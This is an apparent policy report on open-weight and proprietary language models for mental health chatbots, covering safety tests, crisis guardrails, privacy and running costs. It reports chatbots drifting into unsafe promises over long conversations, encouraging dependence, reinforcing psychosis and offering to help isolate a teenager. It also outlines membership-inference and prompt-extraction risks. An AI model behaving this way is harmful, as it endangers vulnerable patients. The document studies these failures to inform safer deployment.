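Therabot, an American research chatbot, used two open-weight models that its developers had fine-tuned on therapy dialogues. Clinicians reviewed its messages during a trial and, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, had to step in 13 times to correct errors such as inappropriate medical advice. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages were about medicines. But a service that copied the chatbot without the clinicians would pass such errors on to patients.

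A model can also do harm by failing to point out a possible problem. Two of Clark's teenagers had stopped taking psychiatric medication, and the boy with mania had told nobody. Only a few of the ten chatbots suggested that this might be a problem.

A model whose first answer is safe may still give unsafe ones later. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open-weight models gave less safe medical answers as a simulated user kept pressing them.

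### Long conversations and dependence

Models can drift in supportive conversations too. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three leading models with simulated users. The models overstepped safe limits after an average of 9.2 turns when the user followed a fixed script, and after 4.6 when the user adapted to the model's replies. They did so mainly by making definite promises or saying there was no risk, apparently to comfort the user. *MHSafeEval* (2026) also found harms that built up over counselling conversations and that tests of single replies missed.

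For *DistressBench*, people trained to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. They recorded a serious failure in 18, including 10 in which the model encouraged emotional dependence and 10 in which it reinforced psychosis. The testers were trying to cause failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users.

A chatbot's warmth can cause harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a chatbot's emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. In Clark's study, some chatbots offered to write a letter persuading the girl's parents that a month in her room was good for her. A real girl who took that advice would have been isolated from everyone who might have helped her get treatment.

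A wrongful-death lawsuit in the United States makes a similar claim about a real teenager, who reportedly became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and later died by suicide. According to Salmani and Lewis, the suit alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect suicidal conversations and sometimes reinforced them. These allegations are not findings, and heavy use before a death doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

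None of this research measured whether using a chatbot delayed anyone's treatment. Delay is a plausible risk where treatment exists. A patient with no treatment available has less to delay, but may still lose contact with friends and relatives who would notice them getting worse.

### Objections to open weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the new examples are harmless. A mental health service can reduce the risk by putting its guidance in the prompt instead, or by running the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning. Customers who fine-tune a proprietary model through its owner need to do the same.

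A more serious objection is that nobody monitors the use of an open-weight model centrally. The owner of a proprietary model can look for dangerous patterns across millions of conversations and correct them for everyone. When clinics run their own copies, the developer cannot see the conversations, and fifty clinics may each have to discover the same fault.

Defenders of open weights can reply that a health service is better placed to monitor its own patients. It may know who they are, speak their language and be able to visit them. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) shows what such monitoring can involve. It describes an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians found no conversations involving suicide risk in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources. They found three conversations about self-injury that lacked a crisis intervention,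 or 0.38% of the 800 on which the audit based its rate. They also checked 600 conversations chosen at random, which can reveal cases that automatic checks miss.

A self-hosted service could run a smaller audit of the same kind, but only if it has clinicians with time to read conversations. Many services would have neither the owner's monitoring nor their own, especially with on-device models.

Critics also point out that nobody can recall a faulty copy of an open-weight model. When the US National Eating Disorders Association heard that its chatbot Tessa was recommending calorie restriction to people recovering from eating disorders, it withdrew the chatbot. Tessa followed written rules and wasn't a language model, but any chatbot that people reach through a central service could be withdrawn the same way. If Jacaranda found a dangerous error in UlizaLlama, the Swahili model it shares with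 other organisations, it could correct its own service that day, but each partner would have to install the correction itself.

The strength of this objection depends on where the model runs. A clinic that hosts the model itself can switch off its copy at once. The problem is worst on phones that rarely connect to the internet. An app can reduce it by checking for safety updates whenever it connects, and by blocking new conversations if it has gone too long without checking.

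### Objections to proprietary models

The owner of a proprietary model can change or withdraw it, sometimes without notice, and a new version may look safer than it is. In *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher overall than Claude Fable 5 (71.6% against 69.4%), but Fable 5 had often returned a blank reply, which counted as zero. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower (72.6% against 74.9%).

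Dated versions only postpone the problem, and hosted open-weight models can disappear too. During the *DistressBench* study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other models became unavailable through the service the researchers used. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same version elsewhere. However, keeping an old version also keeps its faults, and a service that never updates may miss improvements.

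Fable 5's blank replies illustrate a second objection, that outsiders can't inspect a proprietary model's safety settings. The model returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked the reply. The rate was 34% when the user was becoming increasingly agitated and 13% when the user had symptoms of psychosis, but below 1% when the user was planning suicide. The filter seemed to react more to angry or disordered language than to danger. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic, the model's maker, or to the intermediary they used to access it. A clinic whose patient got a blank reply would have no way to find out either.

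A service that builds its own filter around an open-weight model can read and change the filter's rules. But having the weights doesn't show why the model itself behaves as it does. Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, found that DeepSeek's models defended the Chinese government's health policies and that the company hadn't published how it trained them to respond this way. Their examples concern politics, but a developer could also fail to disclose how it trained a model to respond to suicidal patients. Anibal and colleagues add that many hospitals lack the expertise or equipment to correct a biased model. For most clinics, the practical advantage of open weights is being able to test a version that stays the same.

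Proprietary models may also give crisis referrals that don't suit the country. *DistressBench* assumes American crisis services, so a model could score well and still send a patient in Kano to a number that doesn't work there. Open-weight models have the same fault, as the American helpline numbers in the Indian app EmoSApp showed. A service using either kind of model should supply its own list of crisis contacts rather than rely on those the model generates.

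The safeguards around a model probably matter more than its openness. *Beyond Simulations* put questions about suicide, eating disorders and drug use to Ash and six general-purpose models. Ash gave potentially harmful content in 6.2% of replies, while the rates for the general-purpose models ranged from 18% to 52%. Those models included the open-weight DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and the proprietary GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

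### Guardrails for a small clinic

A clinic can put the same four safeguards around either kind of model:

1. **A risk classifier reads every message before the model does.** This is a separate program that looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or psychosis. It should also check the model's replies. The clinic needs to test it on messages in its patients' own language, including local expressions for wanting to die, and set it to flag doubtful cases.
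2. **A fixed crisis reply replaces the model's answer.** Local clinicians write it in advance. It should acknowledge what the person has disclosed, ask whether they are safe now, give one or two contacts and say honestly when a person will respond. The classifier should trigger this reply directly, so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.
3. **An alert reaches a named person.** It should include the patient's phone number, location and recent messages, provided the patient agreed to this when they signed up. If that person doesn't confirm within a few minutes, the alert goes to a second one. Somebody then records what happened and follows up the next day.
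4. **A local referral list supplies the contacts.** It gives each service's opening hours, languages and cost. One member of staff rings every number regularly and removes those that no longer work.

A classifier that flags suicide risk has to balance missed crises against false alarms. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 conversations a week, and the patient is at risk of suicide in 20 of them. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 67 alerts a week, or about ten a day. Only 18 of the 67 will be real, and the classifier will miss two conversations with patients at risk. Staff who answer mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, but a less sensitive classifier would miss more patients. The only way to learn how many it misses is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

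Few of the tools that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had all of these safeguards. Developers most often tried to control the model itself, by fine-tuning it (12 of the 21 tools) or giving it written instructions (9). The review describes filters or risk classifiers in about six tools and some form of human oversight in about seven. Only two studies formally monitored harmful events, and no study defined what would count as one. Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so they provide little evidence of how the safeguards would work for the patients most likely to need them.

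Some tools combine crisis detection with other safeguards. A Belgian research chatbot switched from ChatGPT to prewritten replies with crisis lines whenever it detected a high-risk topic. Clare, a chatbot in Germany, was designed to over-flag possible crises, and people reviewed the flags. It also locked users out of the app when it detected a crisis, which is hard to justify when a person has no other support.

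### When nobody is on call

Suppose a patient writes at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that she can't go on. The classifier flags the message, and the fixed reply appears within seconds. But the helpline it names has been closed since Friday afternoon, and the alert goes to a nurse whose phone is off and who doesn't read it until Monday. The patient gets no help, although all the software worked. She may be worse off than if she had received no reply, if it led her to believe that somebody was coming and so she didn't wake her sister.

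Better software can't close this gap. Vowels and colleagues point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually can't verify a user's identity or location, contact a local service, or confirm that help arrived. They say a service must decide in advance who responds to an alert and when responsibility passes to a clinician.

A small clinic can share an on-call rota with other clinics or arrange for a national helpline to take its alerts at night. Patients can name a relative or neighbour when they sign up, and the fixed reply can then remind them to contact that person. The clinic can also open the chat only when staff are available, although many people need it most at night.

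Some would argue that a clinic should leave the chat open even when nobody is on call, because patients would otherwise have no support overnight. That is reasonable if the fixed reply states the likely wait accurately and at least one contact on the list will answer. If no contact will answer, the clinic would do better to give the model to its counsellors, who can use it during the day and judge its suggestions before a patient sees them.

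Without a connection, an on-device model can show the fixed reply and a list stored on the phone, but it can't alert anybody. This makes it a poor choice for high-risk patients, even where it is the only model that works.

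## Does running a model locally keep conversations private?

When a health service runs a model on its own equipment, no outside company has to receive a patient's message to generate a reply. This improves privacy, but the messaging app, the service's database, its backups and its staff can still expose the message. For many patients, the greatest danger is that someone at home will read it.

### One message, stop by stop

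Suppose a woman in Kano tells a clinic's chatbot on WhatsApp that her husband has started hitting her and that she sometimes wants to die. The message stays in the chat on her phone until she deletes it, and anyone who can unlock the phone can read it.

The message goes next to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. A clinic connects its chatbot to WhatsApp through a Meta service called the Cloud API. According to Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, this service decrypts each message before forwarding it to the clinic, although people often assume that only the recipient can read a WhatsApp message. Meta also manages the encryption keys and keeps messages for up to 30 days. It processes them in its own data centres, but a clinic can choose to have them stored in certain other countries. Meta says that it handles the messages on the clinic's instructions and doesn't automatically use them to choose advertisements.

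Organisations could once run WhatsApp's business software themselves, but Wati, which sells WhatsApp tools to businesses, reports that Meta retired that version in October 2025. A clinic that self-hosts its model and talks to patients on WhatsApp therefore still sends every message through Meta, an American company, in a form Meta can read. Ordinary text messages avoid Meta, but the phone company can read them, as can any authority that can compel it to hand them over. The clinic could build its own app and encrypt messages all the way to its server, but a patient would have to keep that app on her phone.

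The clinic's server saves the message in a database before the model processes it. The Peruvian platform that Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues built to compare GPT-4o and Llama also stores earlier sessions, answers to the PHQ-9, a mood rating from every login and a log of the user's activity. The team encrypts sensitive data and limits what each role can see. But the application runs on Replit, a commercial hosting platform, and on Google's Cloud Run, and it alerts the clinical team to a suicidal patient by email. If the team replaced GPT-4o with a model on a computer in its own office, the stored records, the hosting and the email alerts would stay where they are.

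The database keeps the conversation until the clinic deletes it. Even then, a copy may survive for months on a backup drive in a cupboard. Staff accounts can also expose conversations. If two nurses share a password, or a former employee's login still works, the clinic can't tell who has read what.

The four arrangements differ only at the next stop, where the model reads the message.

| Arrangement | Outsiders who can read the message | How long they keep it | Whose law applies, besides that of the patient's country |
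|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model through its owner's service | The owner, or a cloud company that runs the model for it | Often up to 30 days, sometimes much longer | That of the company's home country and of the country where the server is |
| Open-weight model on someone else's cloud | The hosting company, but not the model's developer | Whatever the host's contract allows | The same |
| Self-hosting | Nobody, if the clinic owns the server; the owner of a rented server could gain access | The clinic decides | None, if the server is in the country and the clinic owns it |
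| On-device model | Nobody, unless the app or the phone sends a copy elsewhere | Until somebody deletes it from the phone | None, while it stays on the phone |

A server's location doesn't by itself determine which country's laws apply to the data on it. American authorities can often demand data that an American company stores abroad, so they may be able to obtain a clinic's records even if the clinic rents its server from Amazon in Cape Town.

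Messages travel the least when the model runs on the user's phone, since they can bypass WhatsApp and the clinic's server. But the phone's automatic backup may copy the chats to a cloud account, and an app that alerts the clinic in a crisis has to send some data off the phone.

### What the owners of proprietary models keep

OpenAI and Anthropic publish fairly detailed terms for organisations that connect to their models by API. In late 2026, these were the main ones:

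| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission |
| Usual retention | Up to 30 days, in logs used to detect abuse | None for most models; 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on |
| Longer retention | Where the law requires it or OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | Up to 2 years if an automatic safety system flags the conversation; also where the law requires it |
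| Option to keep nothing | With OpenAI's approval | On request, but not normally for the Fable and Mythos models |
| Agreement covering American health data | Yes | Yes |

Small technical choices can change how long a provider keeps data. When a developer uses OpenAI's older chat interface in the ordinary way, OpenAI keeps only the abuse logs. The newer interface also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off, and another feature stores whole conversations until the customer deletes them. A clinic that hires a programmer for a month may never learn which of these its system uses.

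The two-year rule in Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies even to customers with a zero-retention or health agreement. This matters particularly for mental health services because a safety filter that reacts to talk of violence or self-harm could flag the conversations that patients would most want deleted.

A clinic may also have little control over where its data goes. OpenAI offers data storage in ten regions, none of them in Africa or Latin America, but runs models in only three of those regions: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. So a clinic in India can have its data stored in India while OpenAI processes the messages somewhere else. The company that holds the data also isn't always the one that made the model. If a clinic uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the messages, so the clinic has to check Amazon's terms rather than Anthropic's.

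Never sending a message to a provider is a stronger guarantee of privacy than relying on the provider to delete it, because the clinic can't check the deletion itself. It has to rely on the contract, outside audits and the provider's wish to keep its customers.

### Is local deployment "inherently" safer?

Many papers on open-weight models in medicine make a stronger claim. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* that running DeepSeek inside a hospital "inherently mitigates the risk of patient data leakage" and is "intrinsically compliant" with strict privacy rules.

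Running a model locally means that no outside provider receives the conversations, so no provider can misuse them in breach of contract, lose them in a break-in or be ordered by a court to hand them over. If the hospital owns the server, running the model also sends no data abroad. But the hospital becomes responsible for securing that server as well as the database it already had. Somebody has to install security updates, close connections that outsiders could use, give each member of staff a separate login and detect break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic employ security teams for this work, while a district clinic may have one person handling all its IT.

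Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek through its own online service rather than running it locally. The hospitals had first removed names, identity numbers and dates from the records they used. The proprietary GPT models had stronger privacy terms in this study, because the researchers bought business versions that exclude customers' data from training by default. They found no such version of DeepSeek, so they switched off a setting that let the company use their data for improvements.

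Even well-funded hospitals have disclosed little about how they prepared to deploy models. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 deployments of DeepSeek. At least 37 were private, meaning that the hospital didn't rely on a public cloud service, and the other 21 didn't specify. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly indicated that the hospital had assessed the model beforehand. Only 5 named any risks, and these concerned the model's answers, such as made-up facts, rather than the security of records. Some hospitals may have tested their security without announcing it, but if leading hospitals can install a model within weeks and publish so little about the checks, a small clinic shouldn't assume its own server is safe.

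A clinic must do much of this work even if it uses a provider's model. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) leaves the customer responsible for securing devices, controlling access, monitoring staff and keeping backups. A clinic that already does these things well can add a model server at modest extra risk and get better privacy than any provider can offer. But a clinic with poor security will leak records under either arrangement, and a local server gives intruders another way in.

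Several clinics could share a server run by a teaching hospital or a ministry, which is more likely than a single clinic to have the staff. But one break-in would then expose the patients of every clinic. The price of secure hosting, which the next section covers, will often determine which option clinics choose.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek is the name of a company, its app, website and API, and a set of model weights that anyone can download. Reports of privacy failures nearly always concern the company's own services.

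In January 2025, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered an immediate limit on DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data, which in effect blocked the service (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The company had told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, but the regulator found otherwise. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, people in Italy were using the web version, and the privacy policy was available only in English.

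The same week, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet. Fortune (2025) reports that the database had no password and contained a large volume of chat history, and that Wiz found it within minutes. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, after Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that they had been passing sensitive user data to its Claude models.

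A hospital that runs the weights on its own server sends DeepSeek nothing, so none of this affects it. The weights can't send data by themselves, but the program that runs them could, so a careful hospital blocks that server's outgoing connections. Anibal and colleagues, who worry about Chinese government influence on health care, make a similar distinction, noting that the company directly controls the app and the API.

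Temsah, Alhasan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek in Healthcare*, show how easily running a model locally gets confused with using the company's hosted service. They recommend DeepSeek for privacy because hospitals can use it offline, then list the Italian order and the exposed database among its privacy problems, although offline use would avoid both. Self-hosting has a similar risk, because even a company with many engineers left a server without a password, and a clinic could easily do the same.

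Some governments restrict the weights as well. In October 2026, the United States published an order requiring most civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, though agencies can ask for exceptions. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes that the government didn't specify the threat. The order doesn't bind a clinic in Kenya, but a charity that supplies software to an American agency would have to check whether its tool is built with DeepSeek.

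### Are commercial models "not HIPAA-compliant"?

Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues write that Gemini, Claude and GPT "are not HIPAA-compliant" and therefore advise health services to run open models such as DeepSeek-R1 on local servers where national law allows it. HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, binds health providers, insurers and the companies that handle patients' data for them.

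The statement is wrong about at least GPT and Claude. The law applies to organisations and how they handle data, so a model can't be compliant or non-compliant by itself. An American clinic that wants an outside company to process patient records signs a business associate agreement, which commits the company to protecting them. OpenAI offers this agreement to health care customers who use its API or ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. In January 2026, two months before the Peruvian paper appeared, OpenAI posted a list of the API services that these customers may use for patient data. Eligible organisations can sign Anthropic's version of the agreement online.

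Under these agreements, a clinic using OpenAI's API needs special retention settings on its account and may not open OpenAI accounts for its patients, who have to reach the model through the clinic's own system. OpenAI also warns that following its guide doesn't guarantee compliance. The agreements don't cover the Free, Plus, Pro or Business versions of ChatGPT, so the statement does hold for the most likely breach, in which a busy nurse pastes a patient's message into a personal ChatGPT account.

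An open-weight model on a local server isn't automatically compliant either. An American clinic that left such a server without a password would be breaking the law even if no outside company were involved.

HIPAA is the wrong test for most of the services discussed here because it doesn't govern clinics in cities like Lima, Nairobi or Dhaka. Kenya, India, Nigeria and South Africa, for example, have their own data protection laws. A clinic outside the United States can still use the agreement American clinics sign under HIPAA as a guide, and ask the provider not to train on patients' words, to delete them by a fixed date, and to report any data breach promptly. The provider may refuse to negotiate with a customer that spends fifty dollars a month.

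### Readers closer to home

Patients usually fear someone they know more than a stranger at a technology company. The woman in Kano has more to fear from her husband, who may own the phone. If he picks it up while the clinic's crisis reply is on the lock screen, he could read it and beat her. Using a self-hosted Llama instead of GPT would not reduce this risk.

It helps if the clinic asks at sign-up whether anyone else uses the phone and when it is safe to write. The clinic can also use a neutral sender name, keep the first line of every message bland because a locked screen may show it, and agree with the patient on a word that ends the conversation. An app can require a PIN and hide old chats, though a husband who finds a locked app may demand to see inside it. For some patients, it is safest to talk to the counsellor in person.

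Because of stigma, patients have more to fear from someone local reading their conversations than from a distant stranger. The young Rwandans whom Ndagijimana describes use AI to avoid being seen at a clinic. If the clinic runs the chatbot on its own server, the people who can open the database may include a patient's cousin or neighbour. Some patients would rather have their conversations stored abroad. A service that self-hosts should at least limit each counsellor to their own patients' conversations and record who opens each one.

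Patients also disclose things that could get them arrested in some countries, such as a suicide attempt, drug use, an abortion or a same-sex relationship. Local hosting can increase this danger because police can enter the clinic where the conversations are stored, with or without a warrant. It is harder for them to compel a foreign company to hand over conversations, but the company may comply, and its own government can also demand them. The safer option depends on which government the patient has reason to fear.

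Anibal and colleagues note that governments of many kinds run surveillance programmes that language models could extend. Reading ten thousand counselling transcripts used to take a team months. A model, possibly the same open-weight one the clinic uses, could search them in an afternoon for anyone who mentions a protest.

In a war zone, an armed group can steal a server or force a nurse to unlock it. Encrypting the disk helps if the server is stolen, but not if the nurse is forced to unlock it. If the records are on a distant server, a colleague elsewhere can cut off access, provided there is a connection.

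Keeping fewer conversations is the one protection that works against all of these readers, because nobody can seize, subpoena or stumble on a conversation that the clinic has deleted. But the crisis alerts and spot checks described in the previous section require keeping some. A reasonable compromise is to keep flagged conversations until someone has followed them up, keep a small random sample for a few weeks with the names removed, and delete the rest within days, including any backups.

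### What a fine-tuned model can give away

Fine-tuning a model on patients' conversations can create another copy of them in the model's weights, where they are hard to recognise or erase. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce its training text. If a passage appears often enough in that text, the model may memorise it, and someone who types the opening words can then get the rest.

The risk is greatest when a model is trained repeatedly on a small dataset, as the Korean diary models were in the study by Han and colleagues. Nothing suggests that those models have leaked training data, but a clinic that used the same method on its own patients' messages should assume that the model has memorised some of them.

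An attacker can learn whether a patient's words were in the training data without extracting a whole passage. With the weights, the attacker can calculate the probability the model assigns to any sentence. If the fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability to a known patient's sentence than the original model did, it was probably trained on that sentence. For a model trained on calls to a suicide helpline, that alone would reveal that the person had called.

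Messages in the training data can identify people even after their names are removed. For example, a message from the only female physics teacher in a small town about losing her son in last year's flood would identify her. It is safer to have clinicians rewrite the cases and change any details the model doesn't need to learn from. A team can also reduce memorization by removing duplicates and making fewer training passes over the data, and can test for it by adding a few invented sentences to the data and checking whether the finished model repeats them. Differential privacy gives stronger protection by limiting how much any one example can change the model's weights and adding random noise during training, but it usually makes the model less accurate, especially when there are few examples.

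If a patient withdraws consent, the clinic can delete the conversation from its database, but to remove it from the weights it has to fine-tune the original model again without that patient's data. Deletion is easy if the clinic instead keeps cases in a separate library and puts the relevant ones in the prompt, as the team in Bangladesh did. Those cases need rewriting too, because a user may get the model to repeat its prompt.

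To fine-tune a proprietary model, a clinic has to upload its conversations, and OpenAI keeps data from fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes it, with no zero-retention option. However, outsiders can't download the fine-tuned model and test it for as long as they like. A clinic can fine-tune an open-weight model without the conversations ever leaving the clinic, but anyone who gets a copy of the resulting weights can test them without limit. A mental health service that wants to share its adapted model, as Jacaranda does, should train it on rewritten cases, because removing the names afterwards can't make a model safe to publish.

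## Which kind of model costs less to run?

A small mental health service usually pays less to buy a model's replies by the token than to run a model on its own machine, whether the model is open-weight or proprietary. Ten sessions of text chat can cost about 11 US cents with OpenAI's cheapest current model, and about the same with a small open-weight model on a hosting company's servers. Paying staff to supervise the chats costs far more.

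### What ten sessions cost in tokens

Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B in Peru and estimated the cost of each model for a patient who has ten 45-minute sessions. Their estimates were $0.22–0.66 for GPT-4o and $0.0017–0.0053 for Llama, depending on whether the model replies once or three times a minute. They calculated these figures by multiplying the number of replies by the average length of a message and a reply, which were 24 and 92 tokens for GPT-4o.

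This leaves out most of what the model reads. A language model doesn't remember the conversation from one reply to the next, so a chat service normally resends the whole conversation with every new message, along with its standing instructions. Suppose a session has 90 exchanges of 116 tokens each, and the instructions take up 500 tokens. The input for the session is then:

- instructions: 90 × 500 = 45,000 tokens
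- earlier exchanges: 116 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 89) = 464,580 tokens
- new messages: 90 × 24 = 2,160 tokens

If the conversation is resent for each reply, a session uses about 512,000 input tokens and 8,280 output tokens. At the prices the Peruvian team used, $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a session costs $0.68. Ten sessions cost about $6.80, compared with $0.44 for the same number of replies under the team's own method. Llama's replies were shorter, and resending the conversation raises its cost for ten sessions to about $0.12.

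The model reprocesses the whole conversation at each exchange, so a session that is twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Ten sessions with GPT-4o cost about $1.90 at 45 exchanges each and about $14.60 at 135. A patient typing on a phone would probably have closer to 45 exchanges per session.

The instructions may also be much longer than 500 tokens. The Peruvian platform, for example, includes therapy manuals in the model's input. A 20,000-token manual, re-sent 90 times a session, would raise the cost of ten sessions with GPT-4o to about $29.

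The GPT-4o price that Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues used looks too low for live chat. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists a standard price of $2.50 for input and $10 for output, twice their figures, which match the batch price in LLM Reference's *Models on OpenAI Batch API*. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*, batch processing costs 50% less and returns replies within 24 hours. That would suit a programme that scores recorded sessions overnight, but not a patient waiting for an answer. The team took its prices from earlier studies, so it may not have known that they were batch prices. At the standard price, ten sessions cost about $13.60.

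Caching lowers the cost further. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. In a long chat nearly all the input is repeated, about 501,000 of the 512,000 tokens in this example. GPT-4o's cached price is half the standard one, so caching could cut the cost of ten sessions to about $7.40. This is the best case, since a provider doesn't always find the stored text. Software for self-hosted models can also cache, which lets one machine serve more patients.

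### Current models

The table applies the same method to prices from 2026. Every row assumes the same conversation, with 90 exchanges a session and 500 tokens of instructions, so only the prices differ. The OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except for GPT-6.2 Astra, which uses Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. DeepInfra and Cloudflare run open-weight models for customers. The DeepInfra prices come from xpay's *DeepInfra Pricing*, except for Gemma, which uses DeepInfra's own listing. The Cloudflare prices come from Cloudflare's *llama-3.1-8b-instruct*.

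| Model | Kind | Price per million tokens, input / output | Ten sessions, no caching | Ten sessions, best-case caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Proprietary | $8 / $40 | $44 | $6 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | $2.50 / $10 | $13.60 | $7.40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Proprietary | $2 / $10 | $11.10 | $1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Cloudflare | Open-weight | $0.28 / $0.83 | $1.50 | No cached price listed |
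| GPT-6 Luna | Proprietary | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.55 | $0.11 |
| A Gemma model on DeepInfra | Open-weight | $0.09 / $0.34 | $0.49 | $0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on DeepInfra | Open-weight | $0.02 / $0.05 | $0.11 | No cached price listed |

In the Peruvian study, the proprietary model cost more than 100 times as much as the open-weight one. That gap has closed among cheaper models. With caching, GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Llama on DeepInfra and less than Gemma, because OpenAI discounts cached input by 90%, while DeepInfra discounts it by less than half for that Gemma model. A service that chooses an open-weight model because proprietary ones are expensive may be relying on 2024 prices.

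None of the counselling tests described earlier covered GPT-6 Luna, so its price does not justify trusting it with patients. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that it scores better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, but on general benchmarks rather than counselling tests.

The choice of host can affect cost more than the choice of model. Cloudflare charges about 14 times as much as DeepInfra to run the same Llama 3.1 8B weights. Cloudflare's version is also limited to 7,968 tokens at once, which this conversation would exceed after about 64 exchanges, and Cloudflare has listed it as deprecated since 30 May 2026. DeepInfra's *Gemma 4 Pricing, Benchmarks & Real-World Cost Analysis* (2026) lists prices from $0.10 to $0.70 per million tokens for the same version of Gemma 4 across seven hosts. DeepInfra is one of the sellers, but a clinic can easily check prices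 like these and change host.

The real bill can be well above the table's figures because many current models generate hidden reasoning before they reply, and providers charge for it as output. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the cached cost of ten sessions would triple to about $0.33. Customers can usually set how much a model reasons, and this setting can greatly affect the cost. When Willison asked GPT-6.2 Sol to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the drawing cost 2.4 cents at the "high" setting and 13.7 cents at "max".

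An open-weight model can save a significant amount of money on speech. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for its live voice model, so ten 45-minute sessions cost $22.50, plus the charge for whatever other model is used for reasoning. Transcribing the same sessions costs $7.65, at $0.017 a minute. Whisper, the open-weight speech recogniser that the Kenyan programme Shamiri uses, can run on a modest graphics card with no charge per minute.

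Both kinds of model cost more to run when patients write in a language that the models split into many tokens. OpenAI charges 10% more when a customer wants its newer models to process data in a particular region.

### When a clinic runs its own machine

Self-hosting replaces a charge per token with a fixed monthly cost. The number of patients at which it becomes cheaper is:

**break-even courses per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (proprietary cost per course − own running cost per course)**

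A course here means ten sessions. On a rented machine the running cost per course is close to zero, because the rent includes electricity.

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the L4, a graphics card with enough memory for a model of 8 billion parameters, at a rental price of $0.69 an hour. Running it all month (730 hours) costs $504. Against GPT-6.1 Sol with caching, the clinic breaks even at 504 ÷ 1.60 = 315 courses a month. The table gives the same calculation for a cheaper card and a much larger machine.

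| Rented machine | Monthly rent | Break-even against GPT-6 Luna | Against GPT-6.1 Sol | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX A5000, for a small model | $197 | 1,900 courses | 120 | 27 |
| One L4, for a small model | $504 | 4,800 courses | 315 | 68 |
| Eight A100s, for the largest DeepSeek R1 | $12,200 | 116,000 courses | 7,600 | 1,700 |

The columns for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-4o make self-hosting on the small cards look better than it should, since a model of 8 billion parameters is unlikely to do as well as either. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI also sells as its small, cheap model, is a fairer comparison. Self-hosting probably can't reach the break-even point against Luna. To provide 4,800 courses a month, one L4 would have to run about 49 conversations at once, day and night, which is likely more than it can hold in memory.

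By contrast, a small clinic that provides 20 courses a month, or 150 hours of chat, would leave the L4 idle for four-fifths of the month even if no two patients ever chatted at the same time. Each course would cost $25. If the clinic rented the L4 only for eight hours on each of 22 working days, it would pay about $121 a month, or $6 a course, plus a few dollars to store the model's file overnight.

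Runpod also offers a "serverless" option that starts a machine when a message arrives and charges only for the time in use, at $0.75 an hour for cards of this class. This suits a service whose patients write at odd hours, but the first patient to write may have to wait while the model loads.

So the clinic with 20 courses a month pays at least $100 more a month to self-host than to use GPT-6 Luna or Llama on DeepInfra. That can be a fair price for keeping messages away from a model provider, but the clinic shouldn't expect self-hosting to save money. Clinics that share a server can divide the cost.

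Whether a large open-weight model is affordable depends on the budget of the service running it. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*, praise the full DeepSeek R1 for its low cost because it "just required eight A100 GPUs" (data-centre graphics cards). The big Beijing teaching hospital where they work may well be able to afford that. But the district of 500,000 people described at the start has about $20,000 a year of government money for mental health, and renting those eight cards would use all of it in seven weeks. Running one L4 card all year would take 30% of the budget.

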